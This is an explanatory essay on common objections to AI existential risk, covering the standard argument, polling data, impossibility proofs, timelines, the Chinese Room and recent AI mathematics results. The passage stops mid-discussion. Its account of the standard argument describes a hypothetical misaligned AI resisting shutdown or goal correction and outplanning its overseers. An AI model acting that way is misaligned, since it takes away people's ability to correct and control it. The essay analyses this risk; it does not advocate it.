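# Common Public Objections to AI Risk and Their Strongest Scholarly Versions

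## What argument do people object to, and which objections do they raise?

Existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the possibility that advanced AI systems will cause human extinction or permanently deprive humanity of control over its future. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good described how a machine able to improve its own intelligence might leave human intelligence far behind, and in 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the argument its best-known modern form in the book *Superintelligence*. The argument reached a much wider public in 2023. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind current AI, left Google that May to speak freely about the danger. That month the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

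People who first hear the argument for AI risk tend to object immediately, and nine objections are especially familiar. Some people say that highly intelligent machines are a long way off, that a computer can't be dangerous because it understands and feels nothing, or that nobody would give one a desire for power. Others expect a highly intelligent AI to be kind, to break down or destroy itself because it sees no point in going on, or to leave people alone or find them worth trading with. Others say that someone could switch it off, that people will merge with the machines and keep up, or that AI already does harm that deserves the attention instead. Most of these would be very good news if true, but which of them would defeat the argument depends on exactly what it claims.

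### The standard argument

Writers number the steps differently, but most versions come down to four steps and a conclusion:

1. AI systems may come to exceed human abilities.
2. The goals of those systems may be misaligned, meaning that they differ from what the makers or users want.
3. Many different goals give a system reasons to gain power and to keep itself running.
4. People may be unable to correct or stop a system that is more capable than they are.
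5. So advanced AI could wipe humanity out or take control of its future for good.

The word "may" in the conclusion is important because proponents disagree widely about how likely the outcome is, and the case for acting requires only that the chance be too large to ignore.

A few terms recur in discussions of these steps. *Superintelligence* is an AI system that far exceeds humans in nearly all cognitive abilities. *Misalignment* is the mismatch in step 2 between the goals a system pursues and what its makers or users want. A *final goal* is something an agent wants for its own sake, while an instrumental goal is something it wants only as a means (a commuter wants a train ticket only to get to work). The *orthogonality thesis* is Bostrom's claim that more or less any level of intelligence can go together with more or less any final goal. It supports step 2 because, if it is true, a system's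 intelligence does not guarantee its goodwill. *Instrumental convergence*, which supports step 3, is the claim that agents with very different final goals would find the same means useful, such as survival and resources.

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) explains how the steps in the argument connect. It is hard to state exactly what one wants. King Midas asked that everything he touched turn to gold, got precisely that, and could no longer eat. An AI system with a slightly wrong objective would similarly deliver what people asked for but not what they meant. Whatever its objective, the system can't achieve it after being shut down, so it has a reason to stay in operation. It also has reasons to acquire resources, improve its own thinking and keep its objective unchanged. Suppose it has improved itself well beyond the human level,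 by the process that Good described. If people then notice that something has gone wrong and try to turn it off or change its goal, its reasons for preserving itself and its objective are also reasons to resist, and it can plan and persuade better than they can.

Swoboda and colleagues distinguish the scenario in the standard argument from one in which people cause a catastrophe, by accident or on purpose, for instance by using AI to design a pathogen. The standard argument concerns only systems that pursue their own goals against human interests, so someone can reject it completely and still think AI could help a terrorist kill millions.

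Two other formulations emphasize points that the four steps leave in the background. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, begins a step earlier, with the claim that superhuman systems are likely to be "goal-directed". Grace lists reasons to expect this: goal-directed systems are economically valuable, and training may produce them even if nobody intends it. One of Grace's objections is that "goal-directed" covers a wide range of systems, from a thermostat to a system that would buy up mines and influence the culture to keep one room at 68 degrees. The standard argument needs systems well towards the latter, but the reasons for expecting goal-directed systems may only support expecting milder ones.

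Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2026), in *AI Survival Stories*, cut the argument down to two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. These three philosophers don't think superintelligence is strictly necessary. Millions of systems of roughly human ability, in charge of large parts of the economy and of weapons, might be enough. They then turn the question round and ask how humanity might survive. They find four main ways:

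- *Technical plateau*: the science proves too hard, and AI never becomes powerful enough.
- *Cultural plateau*: humanity bans the research that would make it so.
- *Alignment*: powerful systems exist, but their goals keep them from destroying humanity.
- *Oversight*: some systems do have destructive goals, but people reliably detect and disable them.

Humanity survives if any one of the four holds. That gives a simple way to put a number on the risk. Let p₁ be the chance that the first barrier fails, p₂ the chance that the second fails given that the first has failed, and so on. The probability of destruction is then

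p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄.

Someone who gives each of the four barriers an even chance of holding gets a one in sixteen chance, or about 6%, that all of them fail. To get below 1% with four equal barriers, they would have to give each one about a 68% chance of holding even after all the earlier ones had failed. Cappelen and colleagues conclude that anyone who wants to rule out a significant risk has to be unreasonably confident in these survival stories. They also think their approach shifts the burden of proof, since the sceptic now has to explain how humanity survives. A sceptic can reply that if nobody has given a good reason to expect powerful systems to come into conflict with people, then p₃ is already small and no elaborate survival story is needed. The arithmetic is still useful for judging objections. Most familiar objections, even the good ones, make one step less likely, which lowers the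 total risk without bringing it to zero.

### What people say when they disagree

*Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, by the think tank Rethink Priorities, has the fullest record of ordinary people's reasons for objecting. In 2023, researchers there showed the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) statement to 1,101 US adults recruited through the online platform Prolific and asked whether they agreed and why. Of these, 31.2% disagreed, and two researchers sorted their 342 written explanations by theme.

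| Theme | Share of those who disagreed | What respondents wrote, in substance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Other priorities | 36% | Climate change, war or pandemics matter more |
| Not extinction | 23.4% | AI will not wipe humanity out, though it may do other harm |
| Not yet | 21.6% | AI is no threat today, or won't be for decades |
| Control | 8.8% | People program AI, regulate it and can shut it off |
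| Benefits | 8.8% | AI does good, and people should embrace it |
| Not capable | 5% | AI lacks the intelligence, feelings or independence to do harm |
| Science fiction | 2.9% | The fear comes from films |
| Not physical | 0.6% | AI has no body |

These are shares of the people who disagreed, and one answer could fall under several themes. Few people gave the answers in the lower rows. About 30 wrote that AI would stay under human control, about 17 that it wasn't capable of harm, and two that it had no body.

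The top row also needs careful reading because the statement itself compares AI with pandemics and nuclear war, which invites people to dispute the comparison. Many did ("It's not nuclear war bad"), but a respondent can do that and still want governments to act on AI. Age may also have raised the figure. Among those who disagreed, 43.3% of the younger half mentioned other priorities, against 27.8% of the older half, and the group's median age was only 30. Rethink Priorities did not weight the sample to match the US population, and a survey with more older people would probably have found a smaller share. People may also have found their stated reasons after making up their minds.

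Four of the nine familiar objections are missing from the table: benevolence, self-destruction, merging with machines, and the idea that a superintelligence would leave people alone or trade with them. The survey does not measure how common these objections are, because respondents wrote brief answers to an open question. A person who is sure that a wise machine would be kind may still write about climate change because it came to mind first.

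The opposition that Rethink Priorities studied was already a minority view in 2023. In an earlier, properly weighted poll by the same organisation, 59% of Americans agreed with the statement and 26% disagreed. Worry has grown since. In 2023, YouGov found that 46% of US adults were very or somewhat concerned that AI would end the human race. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on September 30, 73% were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival and 25% were not. Some of that gap is due to wording, because it is easier to worry that something *could potentially threaten* survival than that it *will* end the human race. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* shows a narrower trend. Since 2023, concern has risen from 42% to 61% among liberals but has barely changed among conservatives,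 moving from 45% to 44%.

A cruder measure avoids leading questions. In each survey, the Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit that works on public awareness of existential risks, asks about 300 Americans to name three events that could cause human extinction within a century, without mentioning AI. The share naming AI rose from 7% in December 2022 to 24% in December 2025 and 34% in the latest round. The organisation doesn't put much weight on the exact figure, since some respondents plainly don't take the questions seriously, but a nearly fivefold rise with the same method is hard to attribute to noise.

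These results don't show that three quarters of Americans now accept the standard argument, because much of the concern about survival may be about misuse. When Quinnipiac University Poll asked which worried people more, 52% chose humans using AI to do harm and 33% chose AI agents acting on their own. But in CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), a September poll, most Americans also worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. One poll directly measured an objection to step 1. Android Central reported that in an October 2025 Yahoo/YouGov poll, 61% of US adults thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would keep improving but never surpass human intelligence.

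People who worry about AI don't necessarily make it a priority, either. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reported a poll of 3,008 registered voters from late May and early June. Of these, 27% said AI was likely to cause human extinction, and 6% put AI among their two most important issues. A quarter of all voters polled thought extinction was likely but didn't put AI in their top two. The most common reply in the 2023 survey, that other things matter more, apparently appeals to many people who accept the risk as well as to those who doubt it.

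### Earlier lists of objections

Alan Turing's 1950 paper *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* answered nine objections to the claim that machines could think. They had little to do with danger, but some recur almost unchanged in the present debate. One was that a machine without feelings does not really think. Another, which Turing took from Ada Lovelace's notes on Charles Babbage's unbuilt computer, was that a machine can do only what people know how to order it to do. In 2023, a respondent to the Rethink Priorities survey similarly wrote that AI "will only do as programed."

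In *AI Risk Skepticism*, the computer scientist Yampolskiy (2021) built on Turing's list and several later ones to catalogue some 35 objections in six groups: priorities, technical matters, AI safety, ethics, bias and miscellaneous. They include "We can Always just Turn it Off" and "Superintelligence is Benevolence". Yampolskiy also quotes from a similar list by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who divides the usual replies into denials that there is a problem, deflections (it can't be solved, or something else matters more) and instant solutions. Russell's list includes "Can't we just merge with the machines?" among the flawed proposals for making AI safe. No heading in Yampolskiy's catalogue covers self-destruction.

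These lists are more useful as inventories than as assessments. Yampolskiy compares doubters with people who deny climate change, and attributes their views to ignorance of the literature, conflicts of interest and wishful thinking. *AI Risk Skepticism*, a longer survey by Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023), distinguishes denialists, who dismiss the danger, from sceptics, who accept some danger but doubt its extent. That distinction is sensible, but the survey then classifies all the objections by the type of mistaken thinking involved, which assumes from the start that none of them is right.

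Some other collections are more neutral. *Why They Disagree* (2025) breaks individual speakers' arguments into chains of premises, groups similar chains and counts the speakers behind each group. One group, with two chains from two speakers, runs from a century of fiction about robot takeovers to the conclusion that public fear is a product of culture. An informal online list, *Taxonomy of AI-risk counterarguments*, groups positions by where each departs from the standard case, taking the rest as given. This is useful because it shows how much of the argument an objector has conceded.

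The lists are also limited by the material available. Swoboda and colleagues point out that the case for existential risk is made in books and journal articles, while the case against it appears mostly in interviews, opinion pieces and social media posts. They found hardly any scholarly work that develops the sceptical position rigorously and systematically, though they named a 2022 paper by Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon as one of the exceptions. To help fill the gap, they reconstructed three popular sceptical arguments with explicit premises, which they call the Distraction Argument, the Argument from Human Frailty and the Checkpoints for Intervention Argument.

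### How to give an objection a fair hearing

Refuting a passer-by's one-line reply is easy and proves very little. It is fairer to test the objection's *scholarly counterpart*, which is the strongest published argument on the same side with stated premises. A *full* counterpart argues for the same conclusion as the lay objection, while a *partial* counterpart argues only for something weaker or narrower. Some objections may have no counterpart.

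One objection is that a more intelligent machine would be kinder. The philosophical argument that every sufficiently rational agent must come to act morally is a full scholarly counterpart to this objection. The weaker argument that intelligence puts some limits on the goals an agent can have is a partial counterpart, because the machine could still be dangerous even if that argument were correct.

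The grade measures how much scholarly support an objection has. A well-supported objection can still be wrong, because its full counterpart may rest on a bad premise. Few scholars write on the sceptical side, so a missing counterpart may only mean that nobody has tried to write one, and the objection could still be right. The next step after grading is therefore to check what critics have said about the premises and whether the behaviour of actual AI systems supports them.

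It also matters where in the standard argument an objection lands.

| Objection | What it contests |
| --- | --- |
| It is too early to worry | When step 1 will come true, and so whether to act now |
| A system that understands and feels nothing is harmless | Step 1 (without understanding, no real ability) and step 3 (without feelings, no motive) |
| Nobody gave it a wish for power | Step 3 |
| A more intelligent machine would be kinder | Step 2, by way of the orthogonality thesis |
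| It would disable or destroy itself | Step 3, where survival is supposed to be useful for almost any goal |
| People could switch it off | Step 4 |
| It would leave people alone or trade with them | The move from steps 1–4 to the conclusion |
| People could merge with AI | Step 4, by closing the gap in ability between people and machines |
| Present harms deserve the attention instead | None of the steps, only what people should do about them |

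The first and last rows differ from the others because someone who thinks it too early, or who would rather deal with present harms, can accept every step of the argument and still not want to spend money on AI risk this year. These two objections are also the closest matches to two of the most common themes in the 2023 survey, "not yet" and "other priorities". The second match is loose, since most of the other priorities people named were things like war and climate change rather than harms from AI. The public doesn't seem to see present harms and extinction as competing concerns. In an early 2025 Rethink Priorities survey of about 5,600 US adults, people who agreed that AI poses significant danger were also more likely to agree that ethical problems such as bias should come before speculative ones.

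How much the seventh objection achieves depends on how existential risk is defined. Suppose AI systems run the world and treat people well, but people can never take back control. This is an existential catastrophe if the definition includes a permanent loss of control. Swoboda and colleagues use the term only for extinction, so they would not count this scenario. Cappelen and colleagues use a definition between these two. They count extinction, near-extinction and a loss of the ability to make meaningful choices, but not a world in which AI has political control and leaves people free in their private lives.

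The nine objections don't include one possibility that Cappelen and colleagues take seriously, that humanity will ban the dangerous research. A few respondents in the 2023 survey mentioned regulation, and in a September 2026 Quinnipiac University poll, 30% of Americans said companies should stop developing powerful AI systems until someone can evaluate their safety. But people who want a ban usually already accept that there is a danger, so they seldom raise the possibility of a ban as an objection.

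Several of the nine objections conflict. A machine that can't understand anything can hardly be wise enough to be kind, and a machine that destroys itself would make a poor trading partner. Asserting all of these at once is contradictory, but someone can consistently hold them as fallbacks: machines probably won't get that far, if they do they will probably be decent, and if they aren't, someone will probably be able to stop them. This is the multiplication of the four barriers again, and it is only as reassuring as the evidence that each barrier would probably hold if the ones before it had failed.

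## Is it too early to worry about machines smarter than people?

About a fifth of those who disagreed with the 2023 extinction statement replied, in effect, "not yet", which can mean several things. Some people think machines smarter than humans are impossible. If they are right, step 1 of the standard argument is false and nobody ever needs to prepare. Others think such machines are possible but a long way off. Still others think people panic about every new technology and assume this is one more case, which isn't really a claim about AI.

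### Arguments that it can't be done

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus made the best-known early case for impossibility in his 1972 book *What Computers Can't Do*. He argued that human skill depends on know-how that people pick up by having bodies and living among other people, and that nobody can write all of it down as explicit rules. This was largely right as a criticism of the AI of the time, since programs made of hand-written rules never got far with ordinary language or ordinary scenes. But current systems learn from examples, so the argument in its original form is now mostly of historical interest.

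*Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024) offers a mathematical proof that nobody can feasibly build a human-like or human-level mind by having a machine learn from examples. Van Rooij and colleagues accept that thinking is a kind of computation, so they agree that such a machine is possible in principle, but they argue that finding it would take an astronomical amount of time and data.

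They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who has advantages that no real engineer has: error-free data about human behaviour and the use of any learning method, including ones that nobody has invented yet. Dr. Ingenia samples pairs of situations and behaviours from a distribution D, and looks for a program A, below some maximum size, that behaves like a person. Success requires very little. If B is the set of all possible behaviours and B_s the set that a human might show in situation s, then a program that chose at random would be right with probability |B_s|/|B|. Dr. Ingenia's method only has to have a non-negligible chance of producing a program for which

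Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n).

Here n measures how complex the situations are, and ε(n) is a margin that may shrink as n grows, but no faster than 1/n^d for some fixed d. If people might do any of 10 things out of 1,000, random choice is right 1% of the time, and the program has to be right slightly more often.

The proof connects this task to a known hard problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. Someone receives examples, each an input labelled 0 or 1, and is promised that either a short, fast program predicts every label or no short program does noticeably better than a coin toss. The computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that finding out which is true is intractable, on the standard assumption that problems of this class have no fast solution. If Dr. Ingenia had a fast learning method, anyone could feed it the labelled examples, test the resulting program on fresh ones and count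 the right answers. A score clearly above half would mean that the perfect program exists, and a score near half would mean that it doesn't. The method would then have solved an intractable problem quickly, so van Rooij and colleagues conclude that no such method can exist.

*Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (Guerzhoy, 2024) identifies a gap in this reasoning. Dr. Ingenia's method has to work on human behaviour, but the examples in Perfect-vs-Chance can follow any distribution that a computer can sample efficiently. Human behaviour is much more orderly. People's chess moves, for instance, follow the rules of chess. A method that uses this order could learn human behaviour well and still fail at Perfect-vs-Chance, so there would be no contradiction. The proof does show that no fast method can learn every pattern a fast program could produce,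 but computer scientists have known that since the 1980s.

Guerzhoy also points out that the proof, if it worked, would rule out tasks that machines have already learned. The mathematics doesn't require D to describe people. If D describes labelled photographs instead, the same steps "prove" that no machine can feasibly learn to classify the images in ImageNet, a standard collection that neural networks learned to classify in 2012. They would even rule out learning to tell bright pictures from dark ones. Guerzhoy claims to have shown only that the feasibility of human-like AI is still an open question.

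Even a repaired proof would mainly concern imitation. Step 1 of the standard argument requires ability rather than resemblance to humans, and a chess engine beats every human player without playing like one. van Rooij and colleagues do extend their conclusion to reasoning and problem-solving because these are also open-ended, but that is hard to reconcile with AI systems that now settle famous open problems in mathematics. They call impressive AI systems "decoys", but a decoy that can break into a hospital's computers is still dangerous. The impossibility claim therefore has at most a partial scholarly counterpart, and its central proof fails.

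### Slow adoption

People who say that powerful AI is far off usually mean that the research will take a long time. The best scholarly version of this objection attributes most of the delay to other causes. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will take decades to transform the economy and society, even if the technology keeps improving. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, so they still expect very large effects.

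New methods (invention) have to become usable products (innovation), people and firms have to decide to use them (adoption), and organisations, laws and habits have to change around them (diffusion). Each stage can happen only so fast. In an example from the legal review journal Jotwell, a better language model is an invention and a legal research tool that runs on it is an innovation, but law firms still have to start using the tool in large numbers. Prospect magazine reports that hospital systems for predicting sepsis have often failed in real use, and that self-driving cars took much longer than their developers expected because so many unusual things happen on roads. Narayanan's slides for the World Bank add the example of factory electrification, which required owners to reorganise the work as well as replace the machinery.

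These delays would matter much less if AI could keep improving in the laboratory alone. Narayanan and Kapoor think it can't, because systems that have already learned from the internet now have to learn by doing, which requires real users. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* contrasts this view with AI 2027, a widely read scenario from 2025 in which a company develops superintelligence in relative isolation.

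The economic evidence so far mostly fits the slow account. According to the World Bank slides, 40% of US adults use generative AI, but for only 0.5–3.5% of working hours. Lambert still called AI "a rounding error in everyday life" in *When will average people feel AI's impact?* (September 2026).

As an objection to existential risk, though, the argument is only partial, because it delays some dangers more than others. A catastrophe in which millions of AI systems run the economy and the weapons can't happen until people have put them in charge, but a system might resist its own developers before it has any customers. In the July keynote *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) said the framework holds "unless and until" there is a break with the past, such as recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. Narayanan takes that possibility seriously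 but is "not particularly losing sleep over it". However, recursive self-improvement has been one of the main reasons for expecting superintelligence since I. J. Good, so a framework that sets it aside can't show that superintelligence is distant.

Karanam reports in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that a University College London team asked researchers in more than 90 countries what worried them most about AI. Of 3,718 answers, 3.4% mentioned existential risk and another 4% named alignment and control. Malicious use came first with 10.6%. These figures are weak evidence that AI researchers side with Narayanan and Kapoor, because the team asked only for people's greatest worry. A researcher who puts the chance of extinction at 5% could easily give a different answer.

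### How well people have predicted AI

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts and found that forecasters had mostly underestimated progress. If capable machines were far off, one would expect them to have overestimated it. The general public and superforecasters (people with excellent records on geopolitical questions) underestimated progress most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Company leaders were a little too optimistic, as what they expected within six months tended to take between six and 18.

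Todd predicted faster AI progress than most forecasters did, but still underestimated it. In August 2025, Todd expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. It reached 94% by September. Most forecasters expected that by the end of 2026, AI would complete with 80% reliability software tasks that take a skilled person three hours. It did so in April. Adoption was also faster than expected. AI helped with 5.7% of work tasks by the end of 2025, compared with a typical forecast of 4%, although neither GDP nor employment has shown a large effect.

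AI progress has been slower than the boldest forecasts predicted. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, compared events with their own scenario and found that measurable progress was about 65% as fast as predicted, an estimate they later revised to about 75%. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, they had predicted a score of 85% by mid-2025, but the best system scored 74.5%. Even so, 75% of the predicted pace is very fast, because the scenario reached superintelligence by the end of 2027.

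Benchmarks like these can exaggerate practical ability, because test questions are tidier than jobs and a good score can leave room for many mistakes. For instance, a system reaches the three-hour mark on software tasks even if it fails one in five of them. Such unreliability supports Narayanan and Kapoor on adoption, since a hospital can't use a system that is only usually right. It also offers some reassurance about dangerous systems, because a plan with 100 steps, each with a 98% chance of success, works only about 13% of the time (0.98^100) if a single mistake ruins it. But errors compound like this only when a system can't notice and repair them, and software tasks, where AI agents have improved so quickly, allow plenty of checking and retrying. Today's mistakes are also only weak evidence that AI systems will still make them in a few decades.

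### Earlier panics and failed predictions

Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*, describes a "panic over rogue synthetic minds" and says safety concerns have taken over public debate at least once every year since 2023. *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics*, a 2020 article by the psychologist Amy Orben, gives a useful scholarly account of such episodes. In 1941 an American paediatrician reported that more than half of the children in a study were severely addicted to crime dramas on the radio and in films. Similar alarms followed over television, video games and social media. In Orben's account, a new technology spreads, adults worry about its effects on the young, and politicians turn to scientists for answers. The scientists start almost from scratch, and public attention shifts to another technology before they have learned much.

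Orben complains that society keeps failing to learn from these episodes. That does not imply the fears were groundless, and it gives us little evidence about whether a machine could escape control. To reach the sceptical conclusion, one must also infer by induction that because earlier alarms were false, this one probably is too.

People who make this induction tend to leave out the earlier warnings that came true. The warnings about asbestos were right, so nobody now calls them a panic. Alexander Fleming correctly warned in 1945 that careless use of penicillin would breed resistant bacteria. Some alarms look false because people acted on them, as governments did when they phased out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer.

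The record of false alarms also suffers from survivorship bias, because nobody would be left to record an extinction. Suppose ten past technologies had each carried a one in five chance of ending humanity. Only about 11% of such histories (0.8^10) would still have people in them, but all of those people would look back on ten false alarms. They would see the same clean record if the risks had been small.

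A sceptic can fairly answer that if new technologies regularly threatened extinction, some of them should have caused lesser disasters that killed, say, a tenth of humanity and left plenty of witnesses. History has no clear case of that, which is at least some evidence against the idea that inventions in general are that dangerous. It is weaker evidence about a technology whose makers, unlike radio's inventors, are trying to exceed human intelligence.

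People also apply the induction to forecasts about AI. van Rooij and colleagues quote the AI pioneer Herbert Simon, who said in 1957 that machines would match the whole range of human problem-solving "in a visible future". In August, AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) listed five settled predictions, four of which had missed, including the one that AI would make radiologists obsolete. But the site is meant to record the loudest predictions, which are usually bold. Cautious predictions have also failed. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* reports that in 2022 experts expected AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030, and it reached that standard in 2025. AI forecasts have been wrong in both directions, which is a reason to take early dates seriously as well as late ones.

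### From "not yet" to "no need to act"

Even if the sceptic is right that nothing dangerous exists yet, whether preparation can wait depends on how long it takes compared with how much time there is.

The best reason for waiting is that early work may be wasted. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy quote the computer scientist Michael Littman, who in 2015 compared designing specific safety mechanisms for advanced AI to engineering airbags before anyone had thought of cars. That worry was reasonable then, but it is less persuasive now that researchers can run safety experiments on systems that do paid work. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy reply that safety mechanisms may take longer to develop than the AI itself, in which case people need the time even if advanced AI is far off.

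Suppose someone thinks dangerous AI is probably distant, and gives a 60% chance that it arrives in 35 years, 30% that it arrives in 15 and 10% that it arrives in five. Suppose also that preparation, including technical research and international rules, is equally likely to take 10 years or 20. (The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature 23 years after the first atomic bomb.) On average, the danger is 26 years away and preparation takes 15, which seems to leave 11 years to spare, so waiting ten years to start looks safe.

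| Danger arrives in | Chance | Late if work starts now | Late if work starts in 10 years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 years | 10% | Always | Always |
| 15 years | 30% | Half the time | Always |
| 35 years | 60% | Never | Never |
| Overall | | 25% | 40% |

Waiting raises the chance of being late from 25% to 40%, even for someone who thinks the danger is most likely 35 years off. Averages don't show this because extra time in the 35-year case doesn't help in the 15-year case. Waiting could still be worthwhile if people learned enough in the meantime to work faster. If preparation then took only four or eight years, the chance of being late would return to 25%. In this example, what they learned would have to cut the work by more than half just to offset the delay.

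Starting too late matters only if the danger is real and earlier preparation would have averted it. Suppose there is a 2% chance that the danger is real and, if it is, a 10% chance that preparation would avert it. If waiting adds a 15% chance of starting too late, it raises the risk of extinction by 0.15 × 0.02 × 0.1, or 0.03 percentage points. Across eight billion people, that is 2.4 million expected deaths. Readers can reasonably distrust a product of guesses, but the guesses would have to be much smaller for the expected deaths to be negligible.

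How much to do now is a harder question, because acting early can do harm too. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that drastic measures against superintelligence would make matters much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology. They still want governments to prioritize reducing uncertainty about AI and building society's resilience to catastrophes now, and both take years. Research and emergency planning are cheap enough to justify even if the danger is probably decades away, but a ban on development needs better evidence that the danger is close.

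Some well-informed people think superintelligence is close. In February 2026, Kokotajlo's median forecast was that AI would fully automate coding in 2029 and reach superintelligence about a year later. Lifland expected full automation of coding in the early 2030s and superintelligence about two years after that. On either schedule, a ten-year programme started today would probably finish too late, and the most useful preparations would be those that people could complete in two or three years.

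## Can a system that understands and feels nothing be dangerous?

Some people would not worry about highly capable AI even if it arrived tomorrow, because they think a computer has no inner life. One person who disagreed with the 2023 extinction statement told Rethink Priorities that AI was unlikely to have a reason to take over "because they don't experience actual emotion". A second doubted that AI could be conscious, and a third wrote that "it's just taking information and rewriting it". People who know a little about chatbots often make this last point more technically, saying that a language model only predicts the next word.

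These replies fail to distinguish between understanding, consciousness and goal-directed agency. To understand something is to grasp what it means. To be conscious is to have experiences, such as feeling the warmth of sunlight. A goal-directed agent acts in ways that tend to bring about particular outcomes. These three don't always occur together. A newborn baby feels hunger but understands very little, and bacteria reliably move away from harmful substances, presumably without feeling or understanding anything. Adults normally have all three, which makes it natural to assume that a machine without one lacks the others. The standard argument requires great ability and some kind of goal-directed agency, so understanding and consciousness matter to it only if ability or agency depends on them.

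### The Chinese Room

The best-known argument that computers understand nothing is a thought experiment in Searle's *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980). Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines being locked in a room while people outside pass in batches of Chinese writing. They also give him rules in English for matching the symbols by shape alone and choosing which symbols to send back. Unknown to him, the batches include a story and questions about it, and the symbols he sends back are answers. Eventually his answers are as good as a native speaker's, but he still doesn't understand the story. A computer running the same program has nothing that he lacks, so Searle concludes that running a program is never enough for understanding.

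The most common response is the systems reply. Its proponents concede that Searle doesn't understand Chinese, but argue that he is only one component, like a computer's processor, and that the whole system, including the rulebook and the notes, does understand. Searle answers that a person could memorise the rulebook, do all the calculations mentally and walk out of the room. That person would then contain the entire system and still not understand Chinese.

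The computer scientist John McCarthy replied in *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"* (1980) that one head could then hold both a person who doesn't understand Chinese and a process that does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *The Chinese Room Argument* describes an addition by the philosopher David Cole. If someone asks the room, in Chinese, how tall it is or what it had for breakfast, the answers won't describe Searle's height or breakfast. So if anyone in the room understands Chinese, it is not Searle, and his ignorance can't settle whether anyone does. This seems right to me as a reply to the memorising move, but it shows only that understanding might be present.

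The most important detail for safety is Searle's stipulation that nobody outside can tell the room's answers from a native speaker's. If people asked the room how to break into a power station's control system, its answers would work as well as a human expert's. Searle's argument is about whether the room understands its answers, and it doesn't limit what the room can do.

### Parrots and new mathematics

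In 2020, the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller applied a similar idea to language models. They imagined a very clever octopus that taps an undersea cable and learns to imitate the messages two islanders send each other. It does well until one islander describes an attacking bear and asks how to make a weapon from some sticks. The octopus has never encountered a bear or a stick, so it can't help. Bender (2026) still uses the example to argue that a learner with access only to the form of language will learn only patterns in that form.

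In 2021 Bender, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and two colleagues gave the idea its famous name in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*. Bender's later post *Stochastic Parrots* quotes the definition of a language model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" according to how they combine in its training data, "without any reference to meaning". Horgan's *An AI Critic Talks to a Tech School* summarizes the 2021 paper's warning that language models worsen climate change and inequality. Those are not extinction risks, but Bender and colleagues clearly thought a system could do harm without understanding anything.

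The description fits current systems less well than it fitted those of 2021. An online essay, *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots*, argues that it never really fitted language models, because it describes a Markov chain, a much simpler program that picks each word by looking up what usually follows the last few. Developers have also added training that rewards the models for good answers, so they no longer learn only to imitate text. They still produce text piece by piece, but that reveals little about how much work goes into choosing each piece. For example, to predict the next line of a correct proof that nobody has written yet, a system has to work out what follows from the earlier lines.

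AI systems have now written such proofs, and two results from 2026 are especially hard to reconcile with the claim that AI only repeats its training data. The first concerns the Jacobian conjecture, about maps that turn one list of numbers into another using only addition and multiplication. Roughly, the conjecture implies that if such a map never squashes space flat near any point, it never sends two different points to the same place. In July, Anthropic's AI model Claude Fable found a map in three dimensions that meets this condition but sends three points to the same place: (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2).

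A blind search would have been very unlikely to find the counterexample, as the mathematician Terence Tao explains in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) on the blog What's new. For the map to qualify, 1,329 quantities all had to be zero, while a general polynomial of the same degree has only 120 coefficients to adjust. Fable also couldn't have looked the answer up, since nobody had found one. In *Locally everywhere does not imply everywhere*, Cook (2026) describes asking Claude about the counterexample shortly after it was announced. Claude replied that none existed and that the conjecture was still open.

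The second result settled the invariant subspace problem, which is whether every bounded linear operator on an infinite-dimensional Hilbert space (a kind of space with well-defined lengths and angles) must map some smaller part of the space, other than the part containing only zero, into itself. In December Anthropic published a five-page proof by Claude that the answer is no. Matemáticas y sus fronteras' *¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?* (2026) notes that mathematicians had announced proofs of the opposite answer in 2013 and 2023, neither of which held up, so Claude can't have copied its conclusion from them. Claude did borrow from others' work, as human mathematicians do. Nine days before it finished, it read a construction that Anthropic's rival OpenAI had used on an easier problem, and then found a different way to join the pieces. Go Check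 Yourself's *GCY's audit of Anthropic's claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026) reports that three separate proof checkers accepted the computer-readable version of the proof.

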